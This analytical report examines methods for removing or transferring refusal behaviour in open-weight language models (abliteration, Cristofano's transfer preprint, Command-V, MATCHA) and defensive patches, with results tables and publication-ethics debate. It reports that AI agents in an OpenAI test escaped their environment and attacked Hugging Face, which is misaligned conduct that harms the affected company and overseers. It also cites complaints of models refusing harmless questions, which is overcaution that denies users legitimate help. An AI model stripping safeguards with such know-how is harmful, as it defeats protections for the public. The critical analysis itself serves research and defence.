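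Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about their tone. He told NPR that some respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, which could draw an isolated person further into the plan. CTC Sentinel makes a similar argument about long conversations, in which a model might ease someone's doubts or take the project seriously without supplying instructions. This effect is plausible, though neither source offers measurements of it. The usual comparison with a search engine would miss it, because a search engine doesn't encourage its users.

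An article in CTC Sentinel argues that a model stripped of its refusals would appeal to terrorists because, on a private computer, it is cheap, simple and hard to detect. The article accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning, but not their conclusion that terrorists are unlikely to change their habits much. The sceptics reason that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and familiar, and that AI makes them somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do. It is too early to say whether many terrorists have found stripped models attractive.

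### The case for models that do not refuse

Weidmann, who calls safety training "censorship", compares an AI model to a search engine and says that people use it for crime because it is a tool. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". He also told NPR that a few large companies decide what is acceptable for everyone else, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is preparing ways to keep his program available in case sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

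Security testers make a narrower, more practical case. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, says defenders need to reproduce what attackers do and to "move as fast as possible". Some people who warn about models stripped of refusals agree that such models have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Hunter says police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack.

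One well-documented incident supports them in part. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. Wolf's account is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders at a bad moment. But he credited an open, adaptable model, and ETN's article doesn't say that anyone had abliterated it. SC Media also reports that some security firms value stripped models, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones for the job.

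Weidmann claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the *Transformer* article. Nobody has the data to check this, for the same reason that nobody can count the misuse. Even if he is right about most users, the harm depends on the few who are not researchers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it.

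The defenders' case is stronger for creating stripped models than for giving them to everybody. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that professionals find them useful for investigating flaws. He also told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal removing the safeguards himself is different from a website distributing the result without restriction. A security firm with skilled staff can remove the safeguards itself. Free distribution mainly helps people who can't, including students and hobbyists as well as unskilled criminals.

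Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model that its developer wholly controls and one with almost no limits, so that users could adapt a model without removing every safeguard.

### How much the paper caused

The paper clearly influenced how people remove refusals. WXXI News reports that NCITE found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models made with any other removal method. The finding is weaker evidence of how many models without refusals would exist if the paper hadn't been published. Uncensored fine-tuned models were already circulating in 2023, and some people who now abliterate a model would otherwise have fine-tuned it or downloaded someone else's version.

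The timing suggests other causes too, since there were about 600 abliterated models in the year the paper appeared and most of the growth came later. Better software is an obvious explanation, but Heretic can't account for all of the growth, because it became popular in February 2026 and the site already had over 4,800 abliterated models in March. Unless uploaders added most of those within a few weeks, people had been making them in large numbers with earlier tools.

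Meanwhile, open models became much more worth altering. By 2026 they were less than a year behind the best closed models, according to an assessment by Bengio and colleagues cited by WXXI News, and small ones could run on ordinary laptops. Irritation with refusals probably also contributed to demand. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity, and Gizmodo suggests that Abliteration.ai is aimed at such people. These factors would have increased demand for models with their refusals removed even if fine-tuning had remained the only way to make them.

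No source separates these influences. It would help to count the models that people uploaded over the same years after removing refusals by fine-tuning. If that count also grew tenfold, better models and wider interest would be the likely cause, whereas a flat count would suggest that the cheaper method mattered more.

If Arditi and colleagues had not published, someone else probably would have published the same thing, because many groups were already studying related patterns. Withholding the paper would therefore likely have delayed the finding, perhaps by months. A delay is useful if developers spend it building better safeguards, but they could hardly have prepared for a weakness that nobody had told them about. Arditi and colleagues' claim about risk seems about right for a determined person in 2024. It was too narrow for what followed, because the method most helped people who would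 never have altered a model themselves.

Publication led to work on defences. Orr describes a 2025 proposal by Abu Shairah and colleagues to train models so that refusal is spread across more of the answer. In their tests, abliteration lowered the refusal rate of models trained this way by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 for ordinary models. None of the five safety-trained models whose refusals Orr removed in March 2026 had been trained this way.

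## The January 2026 paper on transferring refusal removal

The 2024 abliteration method requires finding the refusal direction in each model by using harmful requests to provoke refusals. In January 2026 Tony Cristofano, an independent researcher, posted a preprint that tries to avoid repeating this step after the first model. He found the change that removes refusals in one model, the donor, and re-created it in others, using harmful requests on those models only to test the result. He reports that refusals almost disappeared. He also discussed the risk of misuse and withheld part of his material, though anyone could easily find a substitute.

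### A shared mixture of concepts

Cristofano hypothesizes that refusal is made up of the same concepts in two models even though their coordinates differ. He chose 20 concepts, among them deception, privacy, legal language, corporate politeness, mathematics and coding. He located each one in both models by comparing their activations on prompts about it with their activations on neutral prompts. He then described the donor's refusal direction as a mixture of these concepts, and he calls the list of amounts a recipe. If the hypothesis is right, mixing the recipient's own concepts in the same amounts produces a direction that controls refusal there.

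The toy models A and B from the first section show how this could work. A's refusal direction was (0, 4), and B's internal picture was A's rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. Suppose that in A the concept of deception points along (1, 1) and legal language along (−1, 1). The recipe for A's refusal direction is then two parts of each, which add up to (0, 4). In B the same concepts point along (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the same recipe gives (−4, 0). This is B's refusal direction, found without making B refuse anything.

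The toy case works because the two concepts fully account for the refusal direction and because B is an exact rotation of A. Neither condition is certain to hold in real models. Cristofano calls the idea "a guiding assumption rather than a universal truth". A recipe would miss any part of refusal that depends on something outside the 20 concepts, and he gives complex visual safety rules as an example.

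There is some evidence that training can change the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of one model in different ways. These versions should have had much the same coordinates, so their refusal directions probably differed because their mixtures did. A single recipe is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of safety training, though it might suit the kinds that large developers currently use.

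*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with a similar title, makes a different claim, about how models refuse in 14 languages. A model handles all its languages in one set of coordinates, so comparing its refusals across languages doesn't require a map between models.

Cristofano used only harmless text on the recipient's side, both to locate the concepts and to adjust the method. This restriction is central to the experiment because if harmful requests had shaped the edit in the recipient, success would only have shown that native abliteration works, which people already knew. He also lists his choices and the data he permitted for each, which is more detail than many papers on jailbreaks give.

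Harmless text may reveal little about refusal, but some of the 20 concepts, such as "Safety Flagging" and "Deception/Malicious", are closely related to it. According to an appendix, the prompts came from standard templates filled with benign queries. A question about a famous fraud, for example, would be harmless. But if some prompts were close enough to forbidden subjects to make the recipient start to refuse, they provided some of the information that the restriction was meant to exclude.

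### Results on eight pairs of models

Cristofano tried the method on eight pairs of models, some from the same family and some from different families. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each recipient refused before and after the edit, and its scores on two tests of ability, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

| Donor | Recipient | Refusals, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | MBPP, before → after |
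|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Ministral 14B | 98 → 2 | 78.1 → 77.9 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
| Qwen 8B | Ministral 3B | 95 → 14 | 56.4 → 55.2 | 48.0 → 47.9 |
| Ministral 3B | Qwen 8B | 99 → 5 | 72.0 → 71.5 | 58.4 → 58.1 |
| Ministral 14B | Qwen 2B | 92 → 1 | 44.2 → 43.8 | 31.0 → 30.8 |
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 8B | 99 → 0 | 72.0 → 71.9 | 58.4 → 58.3 |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 14B | 98 → 0 | 78.1 → 78.0 | 62.1 → 62.0 |
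| Qwen 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 94 → 8 | 68.5 → 68.2 | 55.2 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 8B | GLM-4-9B-Chat | 97 → 1 | 81.2 → 81.5 | 65.0 → 65.1 |

Both transfers within a family removed every refusal, as expected if similar models are easier to map. Size had no obvious effect. The two transfers from a larger model to a smaller one in another family left 14% and 1% of refusals in place.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is perhaps the most surprising because this model, unlike its donor, is a mixture of experts, meaning that only some parts of the network process each word. Outsiders can also test the model themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as an open-weight model under a permissive licence.

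To check that the recipe caused the effect, Cristofano repeated one transfer with parts of the method changed. The figures are percentage-point changes for Ministral 3B with Qwen 8B as the donor.

| Version of the edit | Change in refusals | Change in GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −81.0 | −1.2 |
| Random direction of equal size | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Recipe for mathematics instead of refusal | +1.2 | +0.2 |
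| Donor's layers matched to the wrong layers of the recipient | −5.6 | −12.5 |
| No protection for general abilities | −85.2 | −24.1 |

The random direction and the mathematics recipe hardly changed refusals, so the effect depends on the specific edit made to the model. The last row gives the results without the step that keeps the edit away from the parts of the weights that seem to carry general abilities. Refusals fell slightly further, but the model lost over two fifths of its mathematics score. This step matters about as much as the recipe to someone who wants a capable model that doesn't refuse.

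According to the paper, these controls covered four pairs, but it gives results for only one. The transfer worked least well on that pair, so the choice is not a flattering one.

### Whether the donor was needed

None of the controls shows how much the donor contributed. The mathematics recipe's failure is unsurprising, because mathematics has little to do with refusal. A harder test would have mixed the recipient's own directions for safety flagging and deception without using a donor. If that mix had also removed most refusals, the donor would have been unnecessary. The paper would then have shown only that models represent ideas about safety close to their refusals, which is a weaker claim than that they share a recipe.

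*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026), from earlier the same month, gives some reason to suspect this. It describes a native method that uses the same kind of concepts. In one layer of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, those concepts accounted for about 3.5% of the variance in a refusal direction, whereas the toy example above assumes they account for all of it.

The transfer paper may have a better set of concepts, but it doesn't report the corresponding figure. It does report that the strengths of the 20 concepts within the refusal direction correlated at 0.865 between a Qwen model and a Ministral one. This partly supports the hypothesis, because the part of refusal that the concepts capture looks alike in the two models, but it doesn't show that this part is large. A rough match may be enough to switch off refusals, which would explain the results equally well even if refusal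 isn't the same in every model.

A person who wants a model to stop refusing can use the method even if the theory behind it is wrong. The theory does matter for predicting which future models the method will work on and for designing refusals it can't remove.

### How reliable the figures are

A language model, Llama 3 70B, classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer that lectures the user but gives some information, or a full answer. The refusal rate counts only refusals, so it would fall just as much if a model switched to partial answers as if it switched to full ones.

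Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested the same judge on 300 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a simple search for refusal phrases. They were asking whether an answer was a successful jailbreak, and they wrote their own instructions for the judge, so their figure is only a rough guide to its accuracy here. An error rate of one in ten could not make a real refusal rate of 95% look like 14%, but it could easily account for the difference between 1% and 8%.

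Cristofano says that he took 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, but the benchmark's main list has only 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones on matching topics. He probably didn't use the 300 items that Chao and colleagues used to test judges, because 100 of those are harmless, and a model that answered most of the harmless ones could not have had a refusal rate of 99%. He may have drawn on the benchmark's archive of jailbreak prompts, which often has several for the same request, or reworded the 100 requests himself. Either way, the 300 prompts would cover at most 100 different requests, so the evidence would be less varied than the number suggests.

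The margins of error are also narrower than they should be. For a refusal rate of 14% on 300 prompts, an ordinary 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way, but the paper gives 2. On GSM8K, whose full test set has 1,319 questions, a score of 55% has a margin of nearly 3 points, but the paper gives 0.5. The narrow margins may describe the change in a score rather than the score itself, but the table doesn't present them that way.

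This uncertainty weakens the claim that the edited models kept their abilities intact, but not the main result, because refusals fell by far more than any plausible margin of error. The largest reported loss in mathematics, 1.2 points, could reflect no real loss or a loss of several points. The small gain on GLM-4-9B-Chat is similarly uncertain. Cristofano suggests that removing refusals may have reduced interference with the model's reasoning, but he also describes the differences in its scores as statistically non-significant.

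Cristofano submitted the first version on 22 January. Its abstract is the same as the one in the text dated 23 January, so his main claims did not change. He is the preprint's only author and chose the models he tested, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

### Comparison with editing the recipient directly

The paper doesn't compare transfer with a native intervention on the same recipient, though someone deciding whether to use transfer would want to know which works better. Its controls show that the recipe does better than a random direction, which is a much lower standard.

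Cristofano's earlier paper allows a rough comparison because it appears to cover four of the same recipient models. It tested two native methods. One removes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The other first takes out the parts of that difference that overlap with abilities such as logic and coding, then removes what remains. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused, alongside the transfer results.

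| Recipient | Native, simple | Native, refined | Transfer from the other family | Transfer within the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 0 | 0 | 1 | not tested |
| Qwen 8B | 42 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Ministral 3B | 0 | 2 | 14 | not tested |
| Ministral 14B | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Transfer between families never did better than the refined native method, and it did clearly worse on Ministral 3B. Within a family, the two methods performed about equally well. Transfer beat the simple native method on the two larger recipients. The donor's direction had gone through the same refinement as the refined native method's, which probably explains this improvement better than the transfer does.

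The two papers used different tests, and each method benefits from some of the differences. The native figures come from a set of 112 harmful requests. Cristofano seems to have used those same requests to find the direction, and he then refined the edit on whichever ones the model still refused, which makes a score near zero easier to reach. But the earlier paper counted evasive answers as refusals, whereas the transfer paper counted only outright ones. Side effects are even harder to compare, because the earlier paper measured how well an edited model predicts the text of mathematics problems, while the transfer paper measured whether it can solve them.

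The two papers give no evidence that transfer removes refusals more thoroughly than working on the recipient directly. The PRISM study makes this comparison properly, using a different way of mapping between models. Cristofano's method avoids using harmful requests on each new recipient, but the user needs a donor, the set of concepts, a way to match the two models' layers and the protective step. Anyone able to do all that could also abliterate the recipient.

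### The impact statement

Cristofano ends the paper with an impact statement, in which he acknowledges that the method is dual-use and that people could use it to get round safeguards. He lists three precautions. First, he presents the method as a diagnostic instrument and doesn't recommend deploying it. Second, he measured whether refusals disappeared instead of trying to produce harmful content. Third, he says he provides the code and the harmless concept data, but not the harmful requests he used on the donors. The paper gives no address for the code or the data.

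It is fair to call the experiment "diagnostic", because it uses the removal of refusals to measure how alike two models are. Even the protective step has a scientific purpose, since a badly damaged model might stop refusing for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. But the label doesn't limit what a reader can do with the method. Cristofano's earlier paper is less reserved about its aims. It criticizes the simple native method because that method "fails to fully uncensor larger models", which sounds more like the standard for a removal tool.

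He chose not to examine harmful content, which avoids adding dangerous text to the world, but readers can't tell from the paper how much more dangerous an edited model is. The mathematics and programming scores suggest that general ability survived, but they don't show whether the answers to harmful requests were any good.

### What withholding the prompts achieved

To repeat the donor stage, a reader needs requests that the donor refuses. Chao and colleagues publish 100 of them and name several other collections, including the one that Zou and colleagues released in 2023. Cristofano names JailbreakBench as the source of his test prompts. A reader could also write such requests in an afternoon, since asking for something dangerous takes no knowledge of how to make it. With fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, the withheld material would be the answers.

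His own hypothesis is another reason to doubt that withholding the list of requests helped. If refusal is a stable mixture of concepts, any reasonable collection of refused requests should give much the same direction in the donor, so his list has no special value to an attacker. The list would be worth protecting only if the results depended heavily on its exact contents, which would mean refusal is less universal than he claims.

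People who want to check the work lose the most, because they can't find out how 100 requests became 300. He doesn't say whether the requests he used on the donors overlapped with those in the final test, and nobody else can tell without the lists. An overlap would make the test easier, though probably not by enough to explain such large effects. Chao and colleagues created their benchmark partly because many jailbreak studies were impossible to reproduce, which they attribute in part to withheld prompts. They acknowledge that researchers hesitate to publish working attack prompts, but argue that defenders can use them to train models to resist. He could have met both concerns by offering his lists to other researchers on request, but he doesn't mention this in the statement.

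Withholding the code would have hindered misuse more than withholding the prompts. The paper sets out the method in equations, so a skilled reader could still have rebuilt it, but that would have taken time and probably some failed attempts. Withholding the code would also have slowed independent checks, and the author may have thought that delay unjustified for a method that adds so little to existing tools.

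The statement's account of what he released doesn't include finished recipes or edited models. Leaving those out probably did more good than withholding the prompts, although he doesn't list the omission among his precautions. A user with a finished recipe could skip the donor stage and would need no harmful requests, and a user with an edited model wouldn't need the method either.

### "Security by obscurity"

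Cristofano ends his defence by arguing that a transparent understanding of how models refuse will serve safety better than "security by obscurity". The phrase comes from computer security, where it means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Security specialists commonly object that secrets tend to get out, and that openness lets the people responsible for a system find and fix its faults.

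The objection about secrets applies well here because refusal directions had been public knowledge for a year and a half by January 2026, so withholding one more way to use them would have protected very little. The objection about repairs applies less well to open-weight models. The paper contains no defence for new ones and no mention of warning the companies behind the edited models.

Developers can still learn something from the paper. Its results make it less likely that a company's own safety training gives its models weaknesses that other companies' models don't share. It is less clear how a company could act on this. It could try to build refusals from an unusual mixture of concepts so that recipes from other models no longer fit, but an intervention derived from the model itself would probably still work.

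The argument is also somewhat at odds with his decision to withhold the prompts. If obscurity doesn't provide security, hiding a list of requests that anyone could replace is even less likely to provide it. Withholding them may be better understood as a way to show other researchers that he had thought about misuse. Such gestures can help establish a habit of care in a field, but they don't reduce the risk from the paper itself.

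The method needs the recipient's weights, which Cristofano lists as a limitation. He suggests that future researchers look for ways to approximate the same description of refusal in closed models, so that they can audit them from outside. This extension could change the risk most, but the impact statement doesn't discuss it. Outsiders still couldn't edit a closed model, but they might learn what its refusals depend on. That could help them write better jailbreak prompts, like the string that suppressed the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' test. Such a method would threaten the strongest hosted models, which developers can repair, so a private warning before publication would be far more useful than it could have been for this paper.

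## General transfer methods that can add or remove refusals: Command-V and MATCHA

Cristofano built his January 2026 method around refusal. Command-V and MATCHA are more general methods for reusing in one model something a developer has worked out in another. Researchers have used them to transfer refusal removal between models, and also to strengthen refusals, make models reason step by step and detect false answers. These other uses make the decision to publish harder to judge, because much of what the papers offer has nothing to do with getting round safeguards.

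The earlier method, Command-V, came out in June 2025, and a later version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. So when Cristofano posted his preprint, a method for transferring refusal removal had been public, with its code, for seven months.

### Moving a trained behaviour

Developers often change how a model behaves by training an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use an adapter in a different model without retraining it. The method learns a map between the two models from about 1,000 ordinary prompts, such as a request for an email inviting friends to join a book club.

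In the toy models A and B, B's activation is at (−4, 3) when it is about to decline the chemistry question. The map rotates this point a quarter turn clockwise to (3, 4) in A's coordinates. Given that point, an adapter that stops A from refusing outputs a change of (0, −4). The map rotates this change back to (4, 0) in B's coordinates, and adding it moves B's activation to (0, 3), the position of a question B answers. The same map would also transfer an adapter that makes A refuse more often.

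Once the researchers had recorded both models' activations, calculating the map took about six seconds on a laptop. They also point out that if someone shares a donor's recorded activations, other people can use its adapter without downloading the donor or owning a machine that could run it. They present this as a benefit for small devices, but it would equally help someone distribute a harmful adapter.

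### Results in both directions

Wang and colleagues trained adapters to strengthen refusals, using 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They then moved the adapters between two Llama models. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and the percentage of 221 harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and were refused.

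| Recipient | Measure | Unaltered | Adapter trained on the recipient | Transferred adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers | 36.9 | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests refused | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsafe answers | 31.3 | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless requests refused | 3.2 | 8.6 | 14.5 |

The transferred adapter did better than a directly trained one on the larger model, but worse on the smaller model. The result on the larger model overstates the advantage of transfer, because the directly trained adapter had reached 21.1% partway through training and then got worse. Transfer also caused more needless refusals than direct training in both models. The larger model needlessly refused 10 requests instead of 5, a small difference, but the smaller one refused 32 instead of 19, which a user would probably notice.

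The researchers also ran the opposite test, training adapters to make models comply with harmful requests. They moved these adapters among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and into two models from other developers. The test requests were undisguised, and most of the unaltered models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of them. After a transfer, many models gave unsafe answers to between 20% and 80%.

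The best donor was Qwen2.5 7B. Models that received its adapter gave unsafe answers to an average of 41.2% of requests from AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023) and 46.9% of those from HarmBench. For a smaller Qwen model, the rate was about 81% on both. Transfers usually worked better within a model family, and none had much effect on Gemma 2 2B.

Wang and colleagues report that refusal removal could transfer between model families, while stronger refusals and step-by-step reasoning transferred less well between models with different designs. One likely reason is that a model can stop refusing without making fine distinctions, whereas a useful safeguard has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. A rough mapping between models may therefore be good enough to remove refusals but too imprecise to add a useful safeguard.

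Transfer sometimes damaged the recipient model. In the reasoning tests, the altered models did better at arithmetic, but up to 28.8% of their answers weren't in the required format, and a few models produced nothing useful. An altered model may therefore comply with a harmful request but answer it poorly, and the unsafe-answer rates don't measure answer quality.

### Command-V's impact statement

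In a short closing statement, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Command-V "could lower the barrier to entry to use open-weight models for harmful requests". They argue that, for now, it creates no more vulnerability than the models and jailbreak prompts that anyone can already download. They released their code and data but cut part of one example prompt, which they attribute to the source dataset's conditions of use.

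Their argument is another appeal to marginal risk. It is fairly strong when someone wants a popular open model without refusals, because Arditi and colleagues had published a cheap native method a year earlier and people were already uploading the modified models. It is weaker for a model whose refusals nobody has removed, since a ready-made adapter might save some work. Even then, the user could apply the native method to the same weights.

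Command-V is also less convenient to share than a model file altered by Arditi and colleagues' permanent edit. It changes activations while the model runs, so the user needs the adapter, the map and software that can apply both, none of which the edited file requires.

### Refusal removal across 42 pairs

Command-V matches each layer of one model with a single layer at about the same relative depth in the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, which replaces this fixed rule with a small network that learns which layers correspond. Each layer can draw on several layers of the other model, in proportions that vary with the prompt.

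The researchers tested MATCHA on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used each model as a donor for every other, which gives 42 ordered pairs. They trained the maps on the same ordinary prompts as Command-V, with no refusal data. To check a map, they converted one model's activations for a new prompt and looked for the closest match among the other model's real activations. The closest match came from the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time with MATCHA, depending on the models' relative sizes, and 54% to 63% of the time with Command-V.

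The researchers then used each donor's refusal direction to suppress refusals in the other six models. (In their paper, "source" means the recipient, because the map starts from its activations.) The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that received an unsafe answer. The averages come from the paper's results for individual pairs.

| Recipient | Average over six donors | Weakest donor | Strongest donor |
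|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 34 (Qwen 1.5B) | 91 (Qwen 7B) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67 | 37 (Qwen 3B) | 84 (Qwen 7B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 8 (Qwen 1.5B) | 80 (Qwen 7B) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 34 (Qwen 7B) | 66 (Llama 1B) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37 | 6 (Qwen 1.5B) | 51 (Llama 1B) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 2 (Qwen 1.5B) | 30 (Gemma 2B) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 4 (Qwen 3B) | 26 (Qwen 7B) |

The strongest donor in every row came from another family, although in some rows the lead was tiny. Transfer within a family could also fail, as when Qwen 1.5B's direction had almost no effect on Qwen 7B. The Command-V experiments showed a different pattern, and neither paper gives a reliable way to predict which pairs will work. Someone choosing a donor would have to try several, so transfer would save less effort than it is supposed to.

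Within both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger recipients were harder to change. It would be reassuring if this continued above 8 billion parameters, because larger models are the most useful for misuse. But Cristofano saw no effect of size in his eight pairs, and three models per family are too few to establish a trend.

Sudakov and colleagues treat a native intervention as the upper limit on what transfer can achieve. They chart this limit beside each method's average but do not give its value in the text or break it down by model, so it is unclear whether the larger models are harder to steer this way in general or only harder to steer by transfer. Wang and colleagues also set a ceiling when they suppress refusals, using the donor's own result. Neither team claims that transfer removes refusals better than working on the recipient directly.

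The maps needed no refusal data, but the results in the table did depend on sending some harmful requests to the recipient. For each pair, the researchers chose the strength of the intervention by trying several settings on a small separate set of requests, 39 of them harmful. When they kept the donor's setting instead, the average over all 42 pairs fell from about 43% to 36%, and the result for Llama 1B with Qwen 7B as the donor fell from 91% to 19%. Cristofano followed a stricter rule, which barred using harmful text to adjust the recipient.

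A better map did not necessarily remove refusals better. Sudakov and colleagues tried a plain neural network that was much worse than MATCHA at matching activations, but it averaged about 45% on AdvBench across the 42 model pairs, compared with 43% for MATCHA. On JailbreakBench, another test set, both averaged about 49%. Sudakov and colleagues write that MATCHA beats the other methods by a wide margin, but their chart of averages leaves out this network. MATCHA is well ahead of Command-V's way of matching models, which averaged 35% on AdvBench. The network's results support the suspicion raised by Cristofano's results that even a crude match between models can switch off refusals, in which case withholding the best maps would do little to prevent misuse.

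### A detector that also transferred

The same maps can also transfer safety tools. Sudakov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a donor model's activations to recognise when the model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly. They then applied it to other models by converting those models' activations into the donor's coordinates. This detector does not change the recipient model, and it could let the operator of a new model flag doubtful answers without first collecting and labelling thousands of examples.

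The transferred detector scored only 0.66 to 0.69 on average, depending on the models' relative sizes, and about 0.6 with Command-V's maps. Guessing would score 0.5. A company would want a more accurate detector before relying on it, but the result shows that the research has a use apart from changing refusals.

### Who could control access

In MATCHA's one-sentence ethics section, Sudakov and colleagues call the transfer of interventions "dual-use", note that people could use it to weaken safeguards, and recommend "careful safety evaluation and appropriate access controls before deployment". They don't say who should apply the controls or exactly what the controls should cover.

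A company with a closed model could easily follow this advice. If it used MATCHA to install a detector, it could test the altered model before release and restrict who could change it. But outsiders already can't access the model's activations, so these controls would mostly guard against the company's own mistakes and misuse by its staff.

Once a paper and its code are public, the authors can't decide who applies the method to open-weight models or require a safety evaluation first. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host harmful adapters, and a company running altered models for customers could check what they do, but neither can supervise a person working alone on a private machine.

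Researchers have the most control before they publish, when they can decide whether to release code, finished maps or altered models, and which behaviour to demonstrate. Refusal is convenient because public collections of harmful requests and automatic judges already exist. But Command-V also uses step-by-step reasoning, which shows that a general method can be tested on something harmless. Advice about "deployment" doesn't cover these choices, and it is aimed at people who may never read it.

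### Repairing models that have lost their safeguards

Strengthening refusals is useful because, as the first section noted, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are benign. For example, a company may adapt an open model to sort customer complaints and not notice that it now answers dangerous questions. Repeating the safety training after every update would be expensive, so two methods from 2026 try to prepare the repair once and reuse it on many altered models from the same family.

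*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) first weakens the safety training of a copy of the original model. It then trains an adapter that restores the copy's safe behaviour, and attaches the adapter's most useful parts to other fine-tuned models with the same design. Each new model needs only a light adjustment with a few examples.

SafeGene was tested on five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks such as sorting news stories. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by an average of 7.7 percentage points. SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5 points, so on average the repaired models were somewhat safer than the originals. Their accuracy on the four tasks hardly changed.

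Results varied widely around these averages. After one of the tasks, SafeGene lowered the success rate by 26 points on a small Qwen model. On Llama 3 8B, the reductions were only 2.8 to 7.7 points, and the repaired versions still gave harmful answers to 28% to 48% of requests, depending on the task and test set. That is a worthwhile improvement for a company that would otherwise do nothing, but filters and other safeguards would still have to catch many harmful answers.

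*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a method that extracts a direction from the original model and packages it as a small patch that an operator can attach or remove. The patch makes the same kind of edit as Arditi and colleagues' method, but with the opposite aim. Han and Takahashi studied 14 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, including the originals, and also tried some larger ones. Their 15 test sets covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

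In the Llama group, the altered models scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points, putting them above the original. Across all four measures combined, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost. In the Qwen group, it recovered about 36% of the overall loss. The altered Qwen models had not lost safety on average, and most of their decline came from refusing harmless requests, which a patch that encourages refusal is poorly suited to fix. Han and Takahashi found a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness in the Qwen group.

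The survey also suggests that companies should test the models they download, because a model's label can be a poor guide to its behaviour. One Llama model was labelled as abliterated, yet before patching it scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety. Another fine-tuned version of the same original scored 14.2 points below it. The abliteration may have been done badly, or the original may already have failed many of the same tests.

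Both methods protect against accidental damage and can help when outsiders can use the model only through a chat service. They offer little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals, because that person can leave the patch off or remove it. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch withstands white-box attacks.

### Publishing only the protective use

A general map works the same way whether an adapter strengthens refusals or removes them, so researchers can't publish one that works only for protective changes. If Sudakov and colleagues had left out their refusal experiments and reported only the detector, a competent reader could still have combined their map with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Leaving the experiments out would have made the idea less conspicuous, but it would also have deprived other researchers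 of evidence about which models are vulnerable.

Publishing a finished protective patch without the general method would be more selective. This would suit SafeGene and the Safety Direction Adapter, which work within a model family and so don't need a map between unrelated models. But a patch built from a safety direction reveals that direction to anyone who inspects it. Han and Takahashi write that attack and defence can share one representation, and they name publishing such patches as a dual-use risk. The added risk is probably small, because the original model is public and anyone can extract a similar direction from it.

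The benefits should also be judged by what transfer adds. Someone with the recipient model's weights can already train a detector or refusal adapter on it directly, or abliterate it directly, so transfer mainly saves effort. This helps defenders more, because they may have to repair every fine-tuned version they use and repeat the work after each update, while people who want a model without refusals can all share one copy.

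## The PRISM study of transferred and native interventions

If transfer mainly saves effort, it matters how much effectiveness the user gives up. Cristofano didn't compare his transferred edits with native ones, and Sudakov and colleagues charted only an average. In October 2026 Bonás and colleagues posted PRISM, which reports results for both transferred and native interventions on each of three recipient models. The native intervention increased harmful behaviour more than the transferred one in two of the models. In the third, the native intervention barely worked, while the transferred one worked very well.

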